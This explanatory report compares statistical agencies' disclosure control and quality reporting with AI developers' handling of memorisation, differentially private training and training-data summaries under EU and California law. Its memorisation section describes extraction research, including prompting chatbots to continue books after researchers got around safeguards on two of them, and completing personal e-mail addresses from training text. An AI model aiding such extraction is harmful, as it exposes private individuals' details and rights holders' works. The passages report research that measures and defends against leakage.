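A statistic can pass every quality check and still reveal a fact about a person. An agency's promise to use records only for statistical purposes binds its own staff, but anyone may read its tables and combine them with other information. Agencies therefore apply statistical disclosure control, a set of methods that stop published figures from revealing information about individuals.

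### A table with two people in one cell

Agencies start by removing names, addresses and identification numbers, which often isn't enough when a group is small. Suppose an agency plans to publish the incomes of self-employed people in a small town:

| Profession | People | Total income |
|---|---|---|
| Dentists | 2 | €310,000 |
| Plumbers | 14 | €700,000 |
| Shopkeepers | 31 | €1,240,000 |
| All | 47 | €2,250,000 |

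One of the dentists earned €140,000. She subtracts this from the total and learns that the other earned €170,000.

The agency can suppress the dentists' row by leaving it blank. But a reader can recover it by subtracting the plumbers and shopkeepers from the total in the bottom row, so the agency has to blank out a second row. It can instead coarsen the table by merging groups, and report that 16 dentists and plumbers together earned €1,010,000. Both methods give readers less detail.

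Checking one table at a time misses what people can work out by combining many tables and outside sources. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) describes an internal US Census Bureau test that found that linking the 2010 census to commercial datasets could re-identify more than 52 million people. The bureau had protected that census by swapping the records of similar households near each other.

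### The same count with noise

After that test, the bureau adopted differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues had proposed in 2006. It applies to methods that add random noise to a result. A method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's record, and any set of possible results *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

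Here Pr means probability and e is about 2.718. The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's record can change the chance of any result. If ε is 0, each result has the same chance whoever is in the data, so the figures contain no information about it. Protection is strong when ε is small and weakens as ε grows.

For a count, the agency can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and makes large values exponentially rarer. One person changes a count by at most 1, so the typical size of the noise is 1/ε. At ε = 1 the average error is 1, and 95% of errors lie between −3 and 3. If the agency rounds the result, the chance of each published figure is:

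| Published number of dentists | If there are two | If there is one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 11% | 30% |
| 1 | 19% | 39% |
| 2 | 39% | 19% |
| 3 or more | 30% | 11% |

In every row, the larger chance is at most e times the smaller. Suppose a reader knows of one dentist and thinks there is a 50% chance that a neighbour, Anna, is a second. Whatever figure the agency publishes, the reader can't use it to justify raising that estimate above 73%.

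Income totals need far more noise, because one person can change them by a large amount. If the agency capped incomes at €500,000 and kept ε at 1, the average error would be €500,000, which is more than the two dentists earned together. If an agency publishes ten figures that depend on the same person, each with ε = 1, the privacy losses add up to ε = 10, and the factor in the formula rises from 2.7 to about 22,000. Agencies therefore have to set an overall limit and decide which figures to use it on.

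### The American ban on noise

The US government used noise in official figures for decades. In the 2020 census, the Census Bureau applied differential privacy, which adds noise, to the detailed figures that states use to draw voting districts, but not to the state populations that determine each state's seats in Congress. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products*, an order of 4 June 2026, banned noise in new products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The two bureaus must now normally coarsen figures, and may suppress them only as a last resort.

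Critics of noise have a fair point about small groups, because an error of 3 makes little difference to a count of 20,000 but can ruin a count of 2. Early tests of the 2020 method alarmed people who draw district maps, and Alabama sued to stop it but later dropped the case. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) cites concerns that noise made the bureau's statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. According to NC OSBM (2026), North Carolina's state budget office, bureau officials also said the methods were hard to explain, which eroded trust.

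Other criticism is weaker. America First Legal, a group co-founded by one of President Trump's senior aides, claimed in court that noise had shifted seats away from Republican-led states, but the bureau had added no noise to the totals used to allocate seats. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department spokesperson blamed "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" but gave no examples when asked.

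When the bureau introduced differential privacy, its officials argued that faster computers and commercial databases had made older methods unsafe. John Abowd, the chief scientist who led the change, now expects coarsening to remove so much detail from the 2030 figures that most mapmakers won't be able to use them. Johnson and Bowen write in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves protection closer to 1980 census standards, which the bureau itself has called insufficient. The bureau can't return to swapping either, because the order counts it as noise, according to Data Foundation's *Accuracy Access and Confidentiality*.

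The bureau's current leaders defend the order, but they confirmed at a conference in August that they would stop publishing whole datasets because of it (Talking Points Memo, *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, 2026). One official there said that small groups had always been the hardest to protect and had also suffered most from the protection. The ban won't give those groups exact figures, because the law still requires confidentiality, and many will get merged figures or none.

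### The Five Safes

Some research needs more detail than any table can safely give. Many agencies let approved researchers work with individual records under the Five Safes, a framework that asks about five things:

- **Safe projects:** whether the research is a proper use of the data and serves the public.
- **Safe people:** whether the researchers have the training to handle the records and have accepted the rules.
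- **Safe settings:** whether the computer system stops them from copying records out.
- **Safe data:** whether staff have removed identifiers and left only what the project needs.
- **Safe outputs:** whether somebody checks each result before it leaves the system.

Under the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, a Research Accreditation Panel approves researchers, secure environments and projects. According to the UK Statistics Authority's minutes for March 2026, the panel had greatly shortened its decisions by relying more on precedents. The Act excludes most health data, and the panel is exploring a change in the law.

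The US ban on noise doesn't cover reports that outside researchers write with data from the federal secure centres, so these researchers may still use noise as long as they state that their views are their own.

### What a trained model can give away

A statistical agency can read every cell of a table before publishing it, but an AI developer can't read everything its model might write, because users may ask anything. The model's training corpus is full of names, and the model can reproduce a passage word for word, such as a forum post with the writer's e-mail address. It can also state a fact about a named person in new words, after learning it from several pages. Researchers mostly measure word-for-word copying, since software can easily compare two texts.

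The usual test for memorisation gives a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most common method in research and in developers' own release reports. Google applies it to about a million passages from the training data of its small open Gemma models and also counts near matches, in which up to 10% of the text differs. It found detectable memorisation in every ordinary Gemma model, and the rates fell in newer versions.

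Such a match doesn't always mean that a model has memorised the text, because some text is easy to predict. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by testing OLMo 2 32B, a model whose corpus is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training period and 5,000 from entries written later. When the model had to continue for only 10 tokens, it matched 7.54% of the passages from its training period and 1.84% of the later ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was no better than prediction. At 50 tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so nearly all the matches came from memory.

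A model that has memorised little of the average work can still have memorised most of a few. Cooper and colleagues also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on books. They counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any original passage in a later book by the same author. By this standard the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and practically none of *Killer Instinct*. But even with 100,000 attempts per passage, a user could reliably recover only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word.

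Commercial services add safeguards, which have not always been enough. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues gave the models behind four chatbots the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. For the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered at most 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They first had to get around the safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1, but not on the other two. Most attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. Developers have since replaced these models.

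Unlike a famous novel, which appears many times on the web, a private person's details may appear only once. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested whether models reproduce such details. They found 483 real e-mail addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in the Pile, an open training corpus, and gave models trained on it up to 80 tokens of the text before each one. The largest model they tested, Pythia 6.9B, completed 13.6% of them exactly, and the smallest completed 2.7%. E-mail addresses had the highest rate, at nearly 20% for the largest model.

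Those rates probably overstate the danger to any one person. An outsider would seldom have the exact text that precedes an address, and a model may guess an address from a name and employer in the prompt. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) questions earlier findings about personal data on similar grounds. Subramani and colleagues had no control group of addresses that the models had never seen, so nobody can tell how many matches were guesses.

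### Training with differential privacy

Developers can also apply differential privacy to training. At each step, the software limits how far any one example can change the model's parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), then adds noise to the combined change from a large batch of examples. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with one billion parameters. The model still seems to be the largest trained from scratch this way, though it is far smaller than the leading models.

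VaultGemma's guarantee is ε = 2, with an extra allowance (δ) of about one in nine billion. This is strict, but it protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, rather than each person. Someone whose details appear in one sequence is well protected. For someone who appears in ten, the guarantee weakens to ε = 20, and the limit on how much their data can change the probability of any output rises from a factor of about 7 to 485 million. Repeated copies of the same document also count as separate sequences. A census avoids this problem because each person has one record.

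Google's own test detected no memorisation in VaultGemma. Other researchers later tested 15,000 different sequences and found that the model had memorised 7.6% of them exactly, about 30% less than similar models trained without differential privacy. Text that recurs across the web may explain part of the difference between the two tests, since the privacy guarantee is weaker for it.

The model was also much less capable than an ordinary one. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, it answered 11% correctly, compared with 40% for Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size and 6% for GPT-2 from 2019. Google says the model is about as useful overall as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Google Research's *VaultGemma* also reports that adding noise makes training less stable and requires much larger batches and more computation.

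Noise affects rare facts in a model much as it affects small counts in a census. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, asked models to write encyclopaedia articles and used software to check each claim. On scientific topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% of Gemma 3's. In another experiment, they taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none of them, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 rounds of training. The formula treats a private fact about one person the same as an obscure fact about chemistry, because both appear in only a few places.

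Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a smaller dataset, suits differential privacy better. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents private fine-tuning as a way for companies to adapt a model with their own data, a use Google is promoting. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on new articles about AI without noise, its share of correct claims rose from 32.9% to 37.7%. With noise at ε = 8, the share was 31.6%, so the model learned nothing useful from the articles, but the noise didn't noticeably damage what it already knew.

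That result would discourage a company that wants to teach a model its product manuals. It matters less for chat logs, because a developer mainly wants the model to learn from them how to help people, not facts about its customers. A developer also knows which conversations belong to which account, so it could set the guarantee per user rather than per passage.

### Removing personal data and testing the model

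It takes less effort to remove personal data from the corpus first, as agencies do with names. Subramani and colleagues wrote patterns and rules to detect such data and hand-checked 1,750 of the items that these and an older set of detectors had flagged. They estimated that the Pile contains 12.6 million real e-mail addresses among 16.4 million flagged items. Phone numbers were harder to detect, with only about 278,000 real ones among 1.3 million flagged items. Many of the false alarms were other ten-digit numbers, and deleting those does little harm.

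The personal details that detectors miss matter more than their false alarms, but Subramani and colleagues measured only how often a flagged item was real. Software that searches for patterns also can't recognise a story that identifies someone without naming them. Slower software that uses a model finds slightly more, but Subramani and colleagues judged it too slow for a whole corpus. Removing the details that are found may not be enough, since a test of the 2010 census showed that millions of people were still identifiable after their names had been removed.

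A developer should therefore also test the model, just as agencies check outputs before releasing them from a secure environment. It could take personal details from its own corpus, use similar details from outside the corpus as a control, and measure how often the model completes each. Outsiders usually can't run this test on leading models because they don't have the training data. The developer can start before training ends, since Subramani and colleagues found that Pythia 6.9B reproduced personal details about as closely halfway through training as at the end. Testing only a small trial model would be a mistake, because larger models reproduced more.

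A test that finds no leaks does not rule them out. If a developer tested 3,000 e-mail addresses and the model reproduced none, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In a corpus with as many real e-mail addresses as the Pile, that would be up to 12,600 addresses. The test also covers only the prompts the developer tried. A company that sells access to its model can add a filter that blocks personal details in answers, but one that publishes the model's weights cannot control how others run it.

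### Letting outside researchers see the corpus

Subramani and colleagues chose the Pythia models partly because few newer ones have an open corpus. Under the Five Safes, researchers could study a closed corpus without the developer publishing it. They would work on the developer's computers or at a secure centre, run searches and memorisation tests, and take away only counts and rates that someone had checked. Approved researchers already have similar access to Eurostat's job advertisement data.

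The "safe data" rule would need adapting, because nobody can study how a model memorises e-mail addresses if staff have already removed them all from the data. Stricter settings and output checks would have to make up for that. The developer also shouldn't choose its own examiners. In the UK a panel with legal powers approves projects, and a company would need an outside body to do the same.

Output checks could protect both the people in the corpus and the developer's trade secrets, provided the checkers couldn't hold back a result just because it was unwelcome. But developers may have a stronger reason to refuse researchers access. Cooper and colleagues note that lawsuits now frequently cite research on memorisation, and a developer facing copyright claims would be giving researchers the means to produce evidence against it.

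## Telling the public what data were used

Only a few approved researchers will see an agency's records or a developer's corpus, so everyone else depends on what the organisation publishes about its data. Statistical offices publish quality reports, which help readers decide how far to trust a figure. By contrast, the summary of training data that EU law has required AI developers to publish since August 2025 is mainly meant to help people find out whether a developer used their work and enforce their rights.

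### What an agency publishes about a figure

The EU's statistics regulation sets quality criteria for European statistics, such as accuracy, timeliness and comparability, and requires national offices to report to Eurostat on the quality of the data they send. The reports follow a common structure and cover sources and methods, known errors, breaks that make older and newer figures hard to compare, and revision policy.

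Statistical agencies quantify errors and revisions wherever they can. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a margin of error for its monthly change in jobs, recently about 120,000 either way, and a table of revisions going back to 1979. Readers can use the table to judge how unusual a revision is, including the large ones that preceded the dismissal of the bureau's head in 2025.

The European figures on job advertisements are a good example for web data. Their quality report is split between two documents. Eurostat's description of the system covers the sources and the gaps in coverage, and labels the figures experimental. The ten-country assessment by Auno and colleagues covers the rest. Its check of the occupation codes belongs under processing errors, its count of vanished portals under comparability over time, and its comparison of two versions of the dataset under revisions.

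Much of this is unflattering, and a company would be unlikely to advertise it. But an economist can use it to decide, for instance, that the data are too unstable to compare 2018 with 2023 in Germany. Readers can understand all of it without knowing any portal's name.

### The EU's summary of training data

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU, including those that give their models away, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. Developers have to fill in a form, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out. It covers every stage of training, and how much a developer must reveal depends on where the data came from:

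| Kind of data | What the developer must publish | What may stay general or secret |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each "large" one, with a link | The smaller ones |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licences, and for which media (text, images and so on) | Who sold the data and what they contain |
| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones, if already publicly known | All the others |
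| Scraped websites | The crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other 90% of domains, and all individual pages |
| Users' data | Whether it used chats or data from its other products, and which products | The amount |
| Text written by AI models | The names of the models, if they are on the market | Details of unreleased models |

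The developer also describes how it respects owners' refusals and removes illegal content. It gives the size of the data only as one of three ranges, which for text are less than a billion tokens, a billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The largest size in the middle range is 10,000 times the smallest. FineWeb, with 15 trillion tokens, and Llama 4 Scout's training data, with about 40 trillion, would both fall in the top range.

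A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type used for training, so no summary has to name more than 33 text datasets. The rule on domains could reveal much more. Suppose a developer scrapes ten million domains, and the largest supplies twice as much text as the second, three times as much as the third, and so on. The developer would have to name the top 10%, or a million domains, which would supply about 86% of the text. The owners of the other nine million could not tell from the list whether the developer had used their sites. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

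Open Future, which had proposed its own version of the form, criticises the wording of this rule in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025). Its version called for a separate list for each medium, whereas the official form requires a selection that is "representative" across them. A developer could read this as permission to publish a single list, where text-heavy sites might crowd out the sources of images and video.

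The European Commission chose this level of detail to protect trade secrets. The AI Act says the summary should be comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed, so the Commission doesn't require developers to disclose the exact mixture of sources. It asks for little about licensed data because the rights holders signed the contracts and know what they licensed.

The form also leaves out nearly everything in an agency's quality report, including error rates, gaps in coverage and the reasons for choosing a source. The part on removing illegal content expressly excludes the selection of data to make a model more capable, so developers don't have to report filters like those in FineWeb. A developer could complete every field truthfully without telling readers how good its data were.

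The duty applied from 2 August 2025 to models released from that day on. The Commission could enforce it from 2 August 2026, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. If they can't recover some of the information about an older model, they have to say so and explain why. A developer that keeps training a model on new data has to update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

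Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, may check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly. It won't check whether particular works were in the training data.

### How the summaries score

At first the leading developers published almost nothing about their training data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) compares the descriptions that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released alongside new models by December 2025. OpenAI described GPT-5's training data in one sentence, which mentioned public information from the internet, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers.

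Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab, at Trinity College Dublin, and the Mozilla Foundation have since built a way to grade the summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, drew on earlier work on documentation and data quality, including a Eurostat handbook on assessing data quality. The method works like this:

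1. They split the summary into eight sections, seven from the form and one for the document as a whole, and wrote 242 questions about them.
2. Each question gets 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is missing or unclear. Important questions carry more weight.
3. Each question belongs to one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency score. Accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness score.
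4. They average the results for each section, then average the sections, and turn the two totals into grades from A+ to F.

Questions that don't apply to a model don't count, but optional fields do, which rewards developers who volunteer information.

Because of the averaging, the 14 questions on users' data count as much in total as the 46 on scraped websites, so a developer can leave out its list of domains and still get a middling grade. The graders also can't inspect the corpus, so a good grade means the document is clear and thorough, but not necessarily accurate. Although they recorded no disagreements, the second grader checked the first one's marks instead of scoring the summary separately.

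In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues found only five documents to grade, none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. One, which had no official title, was from Microsoft for its small model Phi-4. Microsoft answered a question about data on the form by stating that it follows the law on personal information.

By early December, the lab had found 80 summaries, graded 64 and was still working on the other 16. These grades come from AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, the web page where it publishes them:

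| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Nvidia | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
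| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Ten of the 64 summaries earned at least a B+ for both transparency and usefulness, and all ten came from smaller companies or public and open projects. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored no higher than C+ for transparency and C for usefulness.

In what it calls a preliminary analysis, the lab also counts 46 models that seem to need a summary but have none, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Some of these models may not need their own summary, because one summary can cover several models that share the same data.

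AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published in August, describes the faults behind the low grades. At that time, no developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the form requires it. Most named Common Crawl as a source without saying which of its crawls they had used, so website owners could not look up their own pages. Some wording was noncommittal, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content. Some summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI, for example, had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act instead of with its model documentation.

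### Why developers publish so little

Developers have said little publicly about why their summaries are so short. In January 2026 OpenAI and Google told the news outlet Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required, according to Blankvoort and colleagues. The general reasons are easier to find in lawsuits and developers' past behaviour.

One objection is that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, which xAI argued in its suit against California. Open Future replies that a full summary would reveal no secrets, because developers all train on roughly the same data, which is everything public they can get. If so, their lists of top domains would be nearly identical. This is a guess, since nobody outside the companies has seen the lists, but it fits the design of the form. The valuable knowledge is probably in the filters and the proportions, which the form doesn't cover.

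Legal risk is a stronger reason not to disclose training data. In its February 2023 paper on the first Llama model, Meta disclosed that some of the training data came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. That July, the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other writers sued Meta and used the paper as evidence. Meta's paper on Llama 2, published the same month, described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. The lawsuit may not have caused the change, but it showed companies that disclosure can give plaintiffs evidence.

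Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a developer may rationally choose not to comply with California's disclosure law, because breaking it risks a small penalty while obeying it could give evidence to copyright owners with far larger claims.

Some small developers publish excellent summaries anyway. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) argues that well-funded laboratories should manage what small teams can. This answers any complaint about the work involved, but not the other two reasons, because the small developers had much less to lose. Pleias trains on text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. The Swiss team behind Apertus used openly available data and removed the pages of sites that later closed themselves to AI crawlers. Bria AI uses only licensed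 images, and the form requires very little information about those. A summary is easy to write for developers who chose their sources with publication in mind, while the others have difficulty because of what they collected years ago.

### Enforcement in Brussels and California

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Commission's AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", informal exchanges in which it asks questions and explains the rules. If these fail, it can demand documents, order corrections and impose fines.

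The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the name suggests. He describes the office's approach until then as very cooperative.

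More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the questions went to developers that had not published a summary or had not answered earlier informal questions. She didn't name the companies. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that a company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and then a fine for not answering. A company that did publish a summary, however vague, may therefore not have been questioned this time.

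The requests may still have had some effect, since the number of summaries the Dublin lab had found doubled between early August and early December. New models also came out in those months, so nobody can say how much of the increase was due to enforcement. No developer seems to have been fined over a summary so far.

Since 1 January 2026, California's Training Data Transparency Act has required developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets under twelve headings, including whether the data contain copyrighted works or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and how it cleaned them. Some of these headings are closer to a quality report than anything on the EU form. But the state provides no form, and the first summaries were vague. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, points to OpenAI's statement, which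 lists broad kinds of source, so copyright holders can't tell from it whether their works are included. In March a federal court rejected xAI's challenge to the law, and the company is appealing.

Shen and colleagues doubt that anyone will enforce the law, which doesn't assign enforcement to a particular agency. The state attorney general could sue under a general statute on unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A writer who sued would have to show a financial loss from the missing disclosure itself, not from the use of their book, and could not collect the penalties.

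They compare the problem with American food labels. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both responsible agencies later stopped checking labels this way. Although a chemist can buy food and measure it, an outsider can't measure a training corpus by querying the model, because a model can learn from a text without ever reproducing it.

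### What the lawsuits over pirated books brought out

Court cases have revealed more about some training data than any summary has. According to the 2025 ruling against Anthropic, the company's pirated books came from Books3 (196,640 titles), Library Genesis, or LibGen (at least five million copies), and Pirate Library Mirror (at least two million). Court papers in the case against Meta included employees' discussion of LibGen. Meta's Llama 3 paper had described its data cleaning stage by stage without mentioning LibGen.

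In August 2026, the Dublin lab found that no summary listed any of the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training. This is suspicious but doesn't prove concealment, because the summaries cover recent models, which may not have used the disputed sources. Summaries for older models aren't due until 2027.

Even an honest summary might not have mentioned the books. Since anyone could download LibGen, it would probably count as a public dataset, and a developer has to name one only if it exceeds 3% of the public data. At 100,000 tokens a book, five million books are 500 billion tokens. That is 3.3% of 15 trillion tokens of public data, so the developer would have to name LibGen, but only 2.5% of 20 trillion, where a general description would be enough. Books3 would be about 0.1% in either case.

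The form also covers only data used for training. Anthropic kept its pirated copies in a permanent library, including books it had decided not to train on, and the judge refused to excuse the pirated library. A developer with such a library could leave the unused books out of its summary without breaking any rule.

Under the settlement, Anthropic had to supply a list of the roughly 480,000 works covered, and the administrators put it online so that authors could search for their own books. No transparency law gives authors such a list. The settlement's list had far fewer entries than the seven million copies, partly because it excluded duplicates and books without a timely copyright registration.

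### Whether a report could work without naming every source

Agencies seldom name their sources one by one. The households in a labour force survey are confidential by law, and price statisticians normally keep shops confidential too. ONS has published the individual prices its collectors record, with the region, the type of shop and a code number in place of the shop's name. Eurostat does name Airbnb, Booking, Expedia and Tripadvisor as the suppliers of its figures on short-stay rentals, because it has agreements with all four. A quality report needs to name a source only when the reader must judge that particular source.

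Whether developers could do the same depends on what the reader wants to know. Shen and colleagues match each aim of transparency with the least information that would serve it. A description is enough to judge the steps a developer took to improve its data. To judge whether the data represent a population, an auditor needs a large random sample or the whole corpus. To find out whether a developer used a particular work, a person needs a yes-or-no lookup service.

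A quality report could serve the first aim without naming any website. A developer could group its sites by language and type and publish, for each group, the number of sites, the share of the tokens, the share of pages its filters removed and the error rate from a hand check. For example, the report might show that Swahili news came from 900 sites, that the filters removed 35% of the pages, and that a fifth of those removals were mistakes. These figures would be very useful to a Kenyan company choosing a model but would give developers in other countries little to copy. Groups with only one or two sites would need to be merged, as in any published table.

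It would also partly answer Orr's main objection to the current laws. He argues that a list of contents doesn't explain why a developer included something, and that documents written afterwards make improvised decisions look orderly. European statisticians publish their criteria for ranking job portals. A developer could likewise publish how it selects pages to crawl, and which filters it tried and dropped.

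The weak point is trust. Readers accept an agency's use of codes in place of shop names partly because outsiders, such as the UK's statistics regulator, can check which shops the codes stand for. Developers would need a similar outside check, and the AI Office has the power to request the necessary information. For a small check, an auditor could draw 1,000 passages at random from the corpus, sort them into the published groups and compare the shares with the published ones. For a group reported as 10% of the text, the margin of error would be about 1.9 points.

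The same sample would expose a large hidden source. If 3% of the text came from pirated books, about 30 of the 1,000 passages would come from them. A source the size of Books3, at 0.13% of the text, would be harder to catch. There is a 27% chance that none of it would appear in the sample, and if a single page of a novel did appear, the auditor might not question it. The auditor would also not find a library that the developer kept but never trained on.

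A quality report would not help writers or site owners find their own work, so developers would also need to offer a lookup. The Commission recommends a limited version, in which developers voluntarily tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a domain missing from their published list. If anyone could use the service, competitors could enter millions of domains to rebuild the full list. A developer could prevent this by answering only people who prove that they control the site, for instance by placing a short code on it, as many web services already require.

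A lookup that worked in this way would not reveal trade secrets, but owners could still use it to find out whom to sue. The same is true of a quality report with an accurate row for pirated books. Leaving out the names removes one of developers' two reasons for saying little about their data, the protection of trade secrets. The other, fear of lawsuits, will probably last until the courts settle what developers owe for the material they have already used.
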